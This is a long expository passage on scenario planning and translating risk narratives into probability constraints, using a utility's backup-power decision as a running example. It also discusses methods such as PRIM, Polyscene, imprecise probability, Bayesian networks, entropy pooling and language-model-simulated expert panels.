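Later practitioners turned this way of working into a standard procedure. In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns set out eight stages, beginning with the issue and the time horizon, followed by the driving forces. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) cites a common recommendation that the final set contain no more than three to five scenarios.

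### Should scenarios have probabilities?

According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009), the first generation of planners at Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN insisted that nobody should ever attach probabilities to scenarios. One of their reasons was that a detailed scenario is usually too specific to have a useful probability. If each scenario contains a path for the electricity price, the real price will almost certainly follow none of them exactly. The set may also leave out some futures, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. A government can change the odds of an emissions scenario by acting on it. Many practitioners also want managers to prepare for every scenario in the set, and marking one as most likely would encourage them to plan for that one alone.

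Decision theorists reply that a choice implies some weighting even if nobody writes it down. For a utility that wants to minimise expected loss, buying the plan implies an outage probability above the break-even 1.39%, and declining it implies one below. Calling the scenarios equally plausible does not avoid this weighting. A manager at National Grid, the British network company, said of its energy scenarios in 2014, "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible." If the utility treated "long outage" and "no long outage" as equally probable, it would pay up to 180 million a year for a plan that saves 360 million in an outage. Minimax regret, which National Grid has defended as independent of probabilities, gives the same 180 million limit for these two scenarios. *The Scenario Culture* adds that a planner who drops a scenario as too unlikely has already judged its probability.

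That reply shows that a decision needs some weighting of scenarios, but not that planners need precise numbers. The utility only has to decide whether the true probability is probably above or below 1.39%. Shell's planners weighted their scenarios too. Wack calls the disruption family the most likely outcome, and Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. With just three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be 2.7%. It seems reasonable to leave probabilities out while people are proposing scenarios, because a low number might stop someone from speaking up, and to introduce them when the utility has to decide what protection is worth.

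### Keeping the combinations that fit together

If planners describe each future by a list of factors, each with a few possible states, a computer can search the set of scenarios. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors, and fifteen factors with three states each give about 14.3 million.

In morphological analysis, experts go through the states two at a time and mark the pairs that cannot occur together. A computer then removes every combination that contains such a pair. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, asks for more. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the rule. For a scenario z, the support for state l of factor j is

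θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j; zᵢ, l), summed over every other factor i,

where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario and C is the experts' score. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support, and ties count as consistent.

Suppose the utility's engineers choose three factors: storms, line maintenance across the region, and the supply of mobile plant for hire. They score the influences as follows.

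| If this holds | Thorough maintenance | Neglected maintenance | Ample plant | Scarce plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild storms | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Severe storms | +2 | −2 | −3 | +3 |
| Thorough maintenance | | | +1 | −1 |
| Neglected maintenance | | | −1 | +1 |
| Ample plant | −1 | +1 | | |
| Scarce plant | +1 | −1 | | |

Nothing on the list affects storms, so mild and severe storms tie at zero and either can hold. Mild storms, neglected maintenance and ample plant form a consistent combination, because neglect has a support of 2 + 1 = 3, against −3 for thorough maintenance, and ample plant has 2 − 1 = 1, against −1 for scarce plant. Severe storms, thorough maintenance and scarce plant are also consistent together. The other six combinations are inconsistent.

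One of those six, severe storms with neglected lines and scarce plant, is the worst for the utility. The algorithm discards it because the engineers assumed that severe storms lead to better maintenance. But maintenance takes years to catch up, so the utility would face this scenario in the first severe winter after a run of mild ones. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method describes settled states and does not model sudden breaks between them.

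A single judgement can also change the result. If the engineers thought storm repairs would use up the maintenance budget, they might change the effect of severe storms to −1 for thorough maintenance and +1 for neglect. The two maintenance states would then tie, and the dangerous combination would stay on the list.

### Scenarios as plans

A consistent combination describes an end state but not how the world reached it. Automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, can supply the missing steps. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, presented in 2018, uses planning to explain signals that analysts have observed. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how it works. Analysts say which events tend to cause which others and how likely each link is. The program turns these likelihoods into costs, finds many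 low-cost chains of events that would account for the signals, and groups similar chains into scenarios.

Suppose each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its likelihood, and the utility notices that transformers are taking longer to arrive. One explanation needs two steps with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, so its cost is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. Another needs three steps with a likelihood of 0.5 each, so its cost is 2.08. The longer explanation has the lower cost because its overall likelihood is 12.5%, compared with 10% for the shorter one. Using these costs brings back the weights that Shell's planners rejected, and if the program keeps only the lowest-cost explanations, the analyst may never see a rare one.

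Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a logic program rather than a language model, to avoid that ranking. The analyst lists the possible events, the conditions each one requires, and what each actor wants. She also picks a few drivers, such as whether two countries are at war, and sets a maximum number of events. The program returns one story for each combination of driver values it can reach within that limit. Each story must be coherent, each action must serve its actor's goals or respond to another action, something the organisation cares about must change, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expects. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 problem with at most three events, 14 sequences were possible and two met these requirements: an embargo after a war, and continued growth after the oil cartel split.

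In a larger test, the researchers used news data to describe relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. With up to five events, Polyscene produced eight outcomes, which put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of the five (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States) had exchanged attacks by the start of 2026, and none of the other ten pairs had.

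The starting data already showed tension or hostility in seven pairs, including all three that later went to war. Five pairs drawn at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time, compared with 2.2% for five drawn from all the pairs. Most of the success therefore came from the 2020 news in the starting data, and less came from the search. The researchers also wrote the list of possible events after the wars had happened. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for help and then threatens Russia, so a correct outcome can come with an implausible cause.

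In the shipping tests, Polyscene could not produce events that were missing from its list. One was the shipping line Maersk moving some cargo across Panama by rail in 2024, during a drought at the canal. On the Suez route, Polyscene included both the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, even when the researchers allowed seven events instead of five.

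### Finding where a policy fails

Robust decision making starts from a policy instead of a story. It is meant for deep uncertainty, usually defined as a situation in which people cannot settle on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes (cited in Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026). Planners run a candidate policy through thousands of cases, find the conditions under which it fails, change the policy and run it again. The step that describes the failures is called scenario discovery.

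A common tool for that step is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with the full range of every variable and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one of them to raise the share of failures among the remaining cases. The result is a box, such as "river above this level and repairs longer than this many days". The box's coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density is the share of cases inside it that are failures.

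Suppose the utility's generators stand on high ground but need fuel by road. The engineers run 10,000 cases, with the river level spread evenly from 0 to 5 standard deviations above average and the repair time from 0 to 20 days. The generators run out of fuel when four times the river level plus the repair time exceeds 24, which happens in 3,200 cases.

| Box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
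|---|---|---|---|---|
| River above 3, repairs over 12 days | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 100% |
| River above 2, repairs over 8 days | 3,600 | 2,800 | 88% | 78% |
| River above 1, repairs over 4 days | 6,400 | 3,200 | 100% | 50% |

The first box gives a clear warning but misses half of the failures. The third contains all of them, but also an equal number of cases in which the plan works. An engineer who wants to know how much fuel to store would probably use the second. A reverse stress test would instead return the single most plausible failure, but it requires a reference distribution. PRIM works without one, so its percentages don't measure how often failures will happen. For example, the river is more than 3 standard deviations above average in 40% of these cases, but the probability of this under a Gaussian distribution is 0.13%.

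Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) applied scenario discovery to the euro area in *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, a working paper for the Dutch central bank. They looked for financial shocks that would lead within a year to stagflation or a deflationary recession. They defined both as growth at least 1 percentage point below an assumed norm of 1%, with inflation more than 1 point above 2% for stagflation or more than 1 point below it for a deflationary recession. Each of their 10,000 scenarios combined shocks to six variables: the euro's dollar rate, share prices, bitcoin, US bond yields, and the extra interest on riskier corporate and government bonds. They sampled each shock evenly between fixed limits and ran the scenarios through three versions of a statistical model that forecasts growth, inflation and interest rates from their own past values and the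 shocks. The versions differed mainly in how many past quarters they used.

| Model | Bad outcomes in 10,000 | Conditions that best describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | None |
| Medium | 16 | Share prices fall 30–50% and the euro rises by up to 20% |
| Small | 864 | US yields rise 1–2 points and the government bond spread falls 0.4–2 points |

The medium model's box covered all 16 bad outcomes. The small model had 864 bad outcomes. A box that restricted four variables covered about two-thirds of them, and one that restricted only two covered 774 (90%). Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that planners who describe a scenario too precisely are more likely to overlook others that matter. Boxes also have trouble when both ends of a range are dangerous. In the small model, bad outcomes occurred with both high and low government bond spreads, but the four-variable box covered only one end.

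They also suggest that large models which fit history closely produce too few extremes. But in their appendix, they re-estimated the large model with a Bayesian method, which pulls its coefficients towards simple patterns, and it produced a substantial number of bad outcomes, mostly stagflation. The estimation method therefore matters as well as the model's size. A planner who had used only the first version of the large model would have concluded that no financial shock in the tested range was dangerous.

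The study mostly identifies dangers, but it includes one comparison of policies. When the researchers stopped interest rates from responding to growth and inflation, the medium model produced many more bad outcomes. A full robust decision analysis would compare several policy responses.

Kwakkel and colleagues turn the 774 cases into a "likelihood" of 7.8% by assuming that every draw is equally likely. This figure is a poor guide to real frequencies. Share price falls of at least 30% make up 27% of the range they sampled, yet the largest quarterly fall in their data since 2000 was 24%.

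### Experts played by a language model

All these methods need people to supply factors, scores or a model, which is slow work. Ross and Ross gave this work to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by having it play five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider European context. They instructed the experts to argue, record dissent and not agree too quickly. The simulated panel settled on 15 factors with three states each, then scored every influence and stated its confidence in each score.

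A conventional program then ran 10,000 simulations from 2025 to 2050. In each one, it added random shocks and varied the scores at random, by more where the panel had been less confident. Most simulations moved towards net-zero emissions by 2050. The language model then played ten stakeholders, such as industry and trade unions, who chose one path. It next played three modelling experts, who turned that path into numbers such as a carbon price. In the chosen path, hydrogen plays a limited part and climate policy tightens only in 2045.

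The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can trace any score to the argument behind it, which is seldom possible after a human workshop. The researchers say the process takes days instead of months. But they did not compare the panel's scores with those of real experts, so the study shows that the procedure runs but doesn't test whether its judgements are good. The choice of a net-zero path is also weak evidence, because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050.

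A language model can also draft the simulation. Pei and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain descriptions of two planning problems, one about a polluted lake and the other about a wind-power producer selling into an electricity market. The model turned them into working code for robust decision making, with acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem is a standard benchmark with public code, so the model may have seen a solution in training. The researchers chose the electricity problem partly to test the model on conditions that differed from its training data.

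For the utility, the most useful contribution is probably a longer first list of factors. A formal method can then check how the factors fit together. This check matters because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, language models write scenarios that read smoothly but often contradict themselves.

### Measuring what is missing

PRIM's coverage figure refers only to failures among the cases someone ran, and Polyscene's set is complete only for the events on its list. Neither measures what share of all the ways the utility could fail the analysis includes, and a set of very different scenarios can still omit the flood that stops the fuel trucks.

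Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and their solution partly applies here. Suppose two teams work separately and list 20 and 15 ways a long outage could happen, with 10 on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of what the second found. If the teams are independent, the first team's 20 are about two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 30. Together they have named 25, so about five are still missing. The estimate is usually too low, because some dangers are harder for everyone to think of.

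Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists can fail badly when both lists come from one language model. Two runs might each give 18 items and share 17, which implies a total of 19 and an almost complete list. The estimate would be the same if both runs had missed another 11 items. In the German study, the 10,000 simulations varied the scores but kept the same 15 factors, so more runs could not reveal a sixteenth. Ross and Ross suggest a panel of different AI models, which should help, though models trained on much the same text may share many of the same gaps. The Dutch study has a similar problem. Its models differed on which financial shocks were dangerous, but all used the same six variables.

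A direct test of coverage is to fix a set of scenarios, wait, and count how many later surprises it included. Abdelwahed and colleagues did this in retrospect, so hindsight could have affected the result. Publishing a set today and scoring it in five years would give better evidence. The utility can get an answer sooner by counting the long outages on other grids that its list would have included.

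### What people learn in the room

Wack would have regarded much of this as beside the point. He admits that his first scenarios interested Shell's managers but didn't change what most of them did. No more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that the real task was to change how managers pictured the world, and that managers had to rebuild that picture themselves. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise describes Shell's practice as never really about predicting the future.

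If that is right, having a computer deliver finished scenarios removes the most valuable part of the process. An engineer who has argued about whether severe storms lead to better maintenance is more likely to notice when maintenance starts to slip than one who receives a list of consistent combinations. The utility could keep some of that value by having staff choose the factors and argue over the scores before the search, then explain the resulting boxes in their own words.

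The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is thin, whether or not the planning is done with a computer. Shell is the usual success story. Wack says its managers were ready for the 1973 oil crisis, and that in 1981 Shell sold its excess oil before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling. But this is one company, described by the man who ran the programme, and there is no evidence of what Shell would have done without it. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning reduces biases such as tunnel vision.

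Controlled experiments are beginning to test parts of the process. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports one in which people worked through a simulated exercise and an adapted method made them more prepared to expect surprises. This result is useful to planners worried about events missing from the record, but it is far from showing that participants would buy the right amount of backup power. Showing that would require comparing teams that used scenarios with teams that spent the same time on ordinary analysis.

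## Turning a risk narrative into constraints

Workshops and language models usually describe dangers in prose, which must be translated into inequalities before an optimiser can use it. For example, the utility's engineers give the following risk narrative. The northern line, which carries much of the region's power, has a 1 to 5% chance of failing in any year. If it fails, a long outage is about as likely as not. If it holds, the chance of a long outage is at most 0.1%. Repairs could take up to 14 days. The board will accept a loss of more than 100 million in at most one year in a hundred.

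### Outcomes, probabilities and policies

Before writing any inequality, the translator has to decide what a sentence limits.

| Sentence | Inequality | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs could take up to 14 days | 0 ≤ repair time ≤ 14 | Outcomes (an uncertainty set) |
| The line has a 1 to 5% chance of failing | 0.01 ≤ P(line fails) ≤ 0.05 | Probabilities (an ambiguity set) |
| The board will accept a loss above 100 million at most once a century | P(loss > 100 million) ≤ 0.01 | The policy |

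An uncertainty set does not weight outcomes by likelihood. If the fuel store must cover every repair time up to 14 days, it must hold 14 days of fuel, even if only one storm in a thousand leads to a 14-day repair.

Limits on the policy can be more or less strict. Under a hard constraint, the loss may not exceed 100 million in any listed scenario, so the utility must buy the backup plan as soon as a long outage is on the list. The board's rule is a chance constraint, which lets the utility go without the plan if the outage probability p is at most 1%. A CVaR constraint might require the average loss in the worst 10% of years to stay below 50 million, which lets the utility go without the plan until p reaches 1.25%. Unlike the chance constraint, it is harder to meet when an outage loses 10 billion than when it loses 101 million. With the plan, an outage year costs only 45 million, so the utility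 meets all three constraints at any p.

A sentence such as "a long outage, at most once in 100 years" could belong in any row of the table. As a forecast, it means that p is at most 1%. The worst-case cost is then 4 million without the plan and 5.4 million with it, so the utility does not buy the plan. If the sentence is the board's requirement, the utility must buy the plan whenever p might exceed 1%. A planner who reads it as a limit on outcomes must treat the outage as either impossible, which makes the plan worthless, or certain, which makes it worth up to 360 million a year. The most dangerous mistake is to read a requirement as a forecast, because the planner then assumes away the event that the board wanted to guard against.

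### Probabilities as linear inequalities

The theory of limits on probabilities is called imprecise probability, and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of it. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, illustrates it with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. If w, d and l are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, these judgements become

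w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d, d ≥ l, and w + d + l = 1.

The distributions that satisfy the constraints form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has probability 1/2, and a draw and a loss each have probability 1/4. At the third, all three results are equally likely. The highest and lowest values of any probability or average occur at the corners. So although nobody supplied a number, a win must have a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and a loss a probability of at most 1/3.

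Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, describe a general way to do this. The analyst lists every combination of events and gives each an unknown probability. For the northern line there are four:

- a: the line fails and a long outage follows
- b: the line fails without a long outage
- c: the line holds but a long outage happens anyway
- d: the line holds and there is no long outage

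None can be negative, and they add up to 1. If "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66%, the engineers' statements become

0.01 ≤ a + b ≤ 0.05,

0.33(a + b) ≤ a ≤ 0.66(a + b),

c ≤ 0.001(c + d).

A conditional probability is a fraction, a/(a + b), but multiplying both sides of the inequality by a + b makes it linear. The probability of a long outage is a + c. Its smallest and largest values can be found with two linear programs, which computers solve routinely.

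The lowest figure for each statement gives the smallest value, 0.33 × 0.01, or 0.33%. The largest is 0.66 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 3.4%. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls this step natural extension, which means deriving everything the statements imply without adding assumptions.

The break-even probability of 1.39% lies inside this range, so the engineers' account is not enough to decide whether to buy the plan. At 0.33%, the utility's average yearly cost is 1.3 million without the plan and 5.1 million with it. At 3.4%, the costs are 13.6 million and 6.4 million. Under the worst-case rule, the utility would buy the plan, but that result reflects the caution built into the rule as well as the engineers' evidence.

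Walley interprets such ranges as prices. The lower limit is the most a person would pay for an uncertain reward, and the upper limit is the price above which she would sell it. The plan saves 360p million a year, so the account supports paying up to 1.2 million and refusing to pay more than 12.2 million. At the actual price of 5 million, the utility may reasonably choose either way. If the utility were indifferent, a discount of 100,000 would settle the choice, but here it would not.

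### Which number to refine

The utility can use the same inequalities to decide what to investigate. Learning the exact chance of an outage after a line failure would not settle the decision, because for any value from 33 to 66%, the range for p would still include 1.39%. At 33%, for example, p could be anything from 0.33% to 1.7%. Learning the chance of an outage when the line holds would not settle the decision either.

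Learning how often the line fails could settle whether the utility should buy. If the figure is below about 1.95%, the outage probability stays below break-even whatever the other numbers are, and the utility should not buy. If it is above about 4.2%, the utility should buy. Line failures are also more common than long outages, so records from similar lines should help estimate the figure. At 3%, the decision would depend on the chance of an outage after a failure. The utility should then buy if that chance is above 46% and not buy if it is below 43%.

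The solver can also show that an account contradicts itself. If a second report puts the probability of a long outage at no more than 0.3%, no distribution fits both reports, because the first implies at least 0.33%. In Walley's theory, someone who is willing to bet on such statements can lose money whatever happens. An opponent could offer her these bets:

- She pays 330,000 to receive 1 million if a long outage follows a line failure, with her money back if the line holds.
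- She pays 3,300 to receive 330,000 if the line fails.
- She receives 3,000 and must pay 1 million if there is a long outage from any cause.

Each price matches one of the stated probabilities. She loses 300 in three of the four combinations of events, and 1,000,300 if an outage happens while the line holds. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) covers ways to check for a sure loss like this. Contamination sets, which the paper calls linear-vacuous mixtures, always pass the check.

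### What a summary can lose

Walley shows that a report can lose useful information if it keeps only a range for each event. Suppose engineers put the probability of a long outage at 2 to 4% and believe that storms cause at least as many long outages as the floods that disable the generators do. Storm outages then have a probability of 1 to 4%, and flood outages 0 to 2%. Someone who sees only those ranges could combine 1% for storms with 2% for floods, which the engineers had ruled out. Allowing that combination lowers the minimum chance that the generators would work in a long outage from 1/2 to 1/3.

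Replacing the set with a single distribution loses even more. One popular method picks the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. Walley objects that in the football match this method gives every result a probability of 1/3, as it would for someone who knew nothing about the teams. For the utility, it sets the line's failure rate at 5% only because that is the permitted value closest to an even chance. The outage probability becomes 2.6%, and the utility buys.

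Druzdzel and van der Gaag instead treat every joint distribution that fits the statements as equally likely. In the utility's case, this gives an average outage probability of about 1.75%, which also favours buying. But the assumption gives more weight to high failure rates, so the average failure rate is 3.4% rather than the 3% in the middle of the engineers' range, even though neither method adds any evidence about the line.

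Some statements do not produce linear inequalities. "A long outage is more likely if the line fails than if it holds" compares two unknown conditional probabilities and becomes ad ≥ bc, which multiplies unknowns. Independence assumptions also multiply unknowns, and this makes the problem harder to solve. Long narratives add difficulty too, since 20 yes-or-no events have more than a million combinations.

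### What people mean by "likely"

The engineers' account gave "about as likely as not" a range of 33 to 66%. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines the phrase the same way. Readers who do not know this definition may assume a different range.

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered how much these readings can differ after a March 1951 intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues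 on the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In the utility's case, putting the chance of an outage after a line failure at 20–80% would widen the range for p to 0.2–4.1%. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a later CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

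Kent drew up a five-level scale. The table compares it with the IPCC's scale and with Walley's suggested limits, which are set wide so that most speakers would accept them.

| Level | Kent | IPCC | Walley |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 66–100% | Probable: at least 50% |
| Roughly even | Chances about even: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | About 50%: 40–60% |
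| Less likely than not | Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: at most 50% |
| Lowest level | Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Extremely unlikely: at most 2% |

These scales work poorly for rare disasters because most of the probabilities that matter fall in the lowest level or two. If a report describes a long outage with Kent's lowest term, p is at least 2% and the utility should buy, but with the IPCC's lowest term, p is at most 1% and it should not. Walley's lowest term doesn't settle the decision. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, so the average yearly loss without the plan could be anywhere from 0 to 40 million.

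A phrase that suggests even odds can also hide a lack of knowledge. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they do not know. If an engineer says "fifty-fifty" because she has no idea what would follow a line failure, her answer amounts to a range of 0 to 100%, and the outage probability could be anywhere from 0 to 5.1%. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and he objected to modifying it with words such as "serious" or "distinct".

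The IPCC guidance also separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. "Medium confidence" is not a probability, so a translator should not turn it into 50%. The guidance recommends judging a cause and its effect separately when one depends on the other. The engineers did this by giving one range for the line's failure and another for what would follow if it failed.

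People may not use a published scale. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision", and according to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Asking the engineers for a numerical range and printing it beside the words is therefore safer.

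Even a numerical range can mislead if the original statement had no exact limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes vague evidence, such as "about 2/3", from evidence that is clear but unspecific, such as "between 2/3 and 1". If an engineer says "about 3%", someone else has to choose the ends of the range, and the utility should check whether moving them changes its decision.

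### Causal stories as networks

Many risk narratives describe a chain of causes. A Bayesian network represents each event as a node and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A table at each node gives the event's probability for every combination of its direct causes. Rebonato, in *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, recommends these networks for plausible events that are absent from historical data, like the break-up of the euro, which was a serious prospect in the summer of 2012.

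The utility might build a network from these judgements:

- A severe storm occurs in 10% of years.
- The northern line fails in 20% of years with a severe storm and 1% of other years.
- Mobile plant is unavailable in 60% of years with a severe storm and 5% of other years.
- A long outage follows half of all line failures. For simplicity, none happens otherwise.

The line fails in 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 2.9%, of years, so the probability of a long outage is 1.45%. This is slightly above break-even, but the plan relies on mobile plant, which is often unavailable for the same reason that the line fails. Both problems occur in 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1.25%, of years. Mobile plant is therefore unavailable after 43% of line failures, compared with 10.5% of years overall.

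If a lack of mobile plant halves the plan's saving to 180 million, the average saving in a long outage falls from 360 million to about 283 million. The break-even probability rises to 1.77%, so the utility should no longer buy. A planner who treated the line and the mobile plant as independent would calculate a break-even probability of 1.47% and think the decision was much closer.

The network also requires only seven numbers, while a full distribution over four yes-or-no events requires 15. *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (2017) attributes this kind of simplification to conditional independence. For example, once the planner knows whether the line has failed, learning about the storm does not change the chance of a long outage. This assumption fails if storms also slow repairs, in which case the network needs another arrow from the storm to the outage.

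Any numbers between 0 and 1 in the tables produce a consistent distribution. This is convenient, but it means the engineers cannot use the network to find contradictions in their beliefs, as they could with a linear program. Instead, they have to compare its results with something else they know, such as how often mobile plant has been unavailable.

Rebonato adds two requirements for financial stress tests. First, as the probability of the crisis shrinks to zero, the model should return smoothly to its ordinary correlations. Second, the shocks should be financially consistent with one another. A large bank may have to deal with around 100,000 prices, and if analysts choose the price changes by hand, the combination may offer traders an almost certain profit. They should instead choose shocks to a few underlying factors and derive the price changes from those. Similarly, if the utility's engineers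 choose the load on each line by hand, the resulting pattern may be physically impossible.

### Adjusting an existing model

A planner who already has a simulation can adjust it to match the narrative. Meucci (2010), in *Fully Flexible Views*, calls his method entropy pooling. It keeps the simulated scenarios but changes their probabilities from p₁, p₂, ... to new values q₁, q₂, .... The new values must satisfy the experts' statements, which Meucci calls views, and among all the values that do so, the method chooses those that minimise

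Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ),

the KL divergence from the original distribution.

The utility's earlier simulation had 120 long outages in 10,000 years. Suppose the northern line failed in 220 of those years, and 112 of the outages followed those failures while the other eight happened with the line intact. Engineers then report that the line fails in 4% of years. Entropy pooling raises the combined probability of the 220 failure years from 2.2% to 4% and lowers that of the other years to 96%. Within each group, the years keep their relative probabilities because the new information gives no reason to change them. The probability of a long outage rises from 1.2% to 2.1%, so the utility now buys.

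The planner can also account for doubts about the engineers' view. Meucci mixes the adjusted and original distributions, giving the adjusted one a weight c that represents confidence in the view. With c at 50%, the outage probability is about 1.66%. The utility buys if c exceeds about 21%. With several experts, the planner can mix their adjusted distributions and give more weight to the experts with better track records.

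Experts can express many kinds of view in this framework, such as that one factor will on average exceed another, or that extreme values are more common than the model assumes. Dey, Juneja and Murthy (2014), in *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models*, extend the method to views about a whole distribution. When they specified more extreme losses for a portfolio than the original model implied, the method also produced more extreme losses for the securities in it. The utility could similarly specify a full distribution of repair times and let the method adjust the related factors.

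Given ranges, entropy pooling returns a single probability, while imprecise probability returns an interval. The original simulation already fits everything the engineers said at first. In it, the line fails in 2.2% of years, an outage follows 51% of failures, and outages happen in 0.08% of the other years. Entropy pooling therefore leaves the simulation unchanged and returns 1.2%, so the utility does not buy. Walley's method gives 0.33% to 3.4% from the same statements. The 1.2% figure is useful only if the utility has good reason to trust the simulation, because the figure did not come from the engineers' account.

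Like a KL ball, entropy pooling cannot give weight to an event that has zero probability under the original distribution. If no simulated year has a flood that disables the generators, the utility has to add scenarios with such a flood before reweighting.

### What resists translation

Narratives are often vaguer about severity than about likelihood, and words such as "devastating" have no widely used scale. If the plan always prevents 90% of the damage and p lies between 0.33% and 3.4%, the probability affects the decision only for losses between about 164 million and 1.7 billion. Anywhere in that range of p, the plan is not worth buying if a devastating outage costs 150 million, and is worth buying if it costs 2 billion. An analyst who spends weeks refining p but accepts a guess about the damage might do better to work on the damage estimate.

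Meucci suggests translating "bearish" as one standard deviation below the model's average and "very bearish" as two, though he calls these multipliers ad hoc. If a utility translated "severe storm" the same way, the scenario's severity would depend on how much its ordinary weather varies, regardless of what the writer had in mind.

A narrative may also leave out the mechanism. "A cyberattack could shut down the grid" includes no steps that could be given conditional probabilities, so it implies only that p is above zero. Krause, Fox and Judson (2013), in *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?*, describe a similar problem with chemicals that might cause cancer. Researchers give animals high doses and then estimate the effect of low doses on people. Different formulas that fit the same high-dose data can give estimates of the low-dose risk that differ by many orders of magnitude.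 Krause et al. argue that a numerical estimate may be meaningless in such cases.

They propose defining words by the state of the arguments instead. In one scheme they discuss, a claim is "plausible" if someone can make a consistent argument for it, and "probable" if nobody can also make a consistent argument against it. The utility could use these terms to decide which cyberattack reports deserve further work, but not to compare an attack with the cost of the plan, because a claim that is "probable" in this sense might have any probability. Kutej and Rass note that many methods for representing uncertainty implicitly assume that people can formalise at least part of what they know.

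Precautions can make a reasonable warning look false. Krause and colleagues give the example of residents who think a road is dangerous and keep their children away from it. Few accidents happen, so an authority that judges danger by the number of deaths concludes that the road is safe. The northern line might likewise have no recorded failures because operators reduce its load before every storm. The engineers should then state its chance of failure both with and without that precaution, since a policy that drops the precaution would change that chance.

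Statements about unlisted events are the hardest to turn into constraints. "Something we have not thought of could cause a long outage" fits none of the combinations a, b, c and d if the unknown event would also change the damage or disable the backup plan. The "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed does not solve this, because it has no damage figure.

The utility can still turn such a warning into a limit on the policy. For example, the board could require every hospital to have 72 hours of backup power, whatever causes the outage. Engineers can test a hospital's supply by disconnecting it from the grid. Neither the rule nor the test requires knowing what might cause an outage or how likely it is, but the board still has to decide how much 72 hours of protection is worth.

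## How well language models translate narratives into numbers

A person can easily translate one paragraph about the northern line by hand, but a utility may have hundreds of pages of warnings. Researchers have therefore tried using language models, usually in five steps. First, the model reads the text and fills in fixed fields, such as an outage's length, damage and probability. Second, a program rejects entries that are impossible or contradict one another. Third, the model writes the optimisation problem, including any linear limits on probabilities. Fourth, a solver finds the best policy. Finally, a person reviews the result.

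*Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (Talebi, 2025) describes an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that split the writing step further. ChatGPT first separated the decisions made before the uncertain event from those made after it. The utility, for example, buys the backup plan before a long outage and hires extra plant afterward. ChatGPT then wrote the objective and constraints, repeating the constraints on later decisions once for each scenario.

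### Severity comes from the prompt

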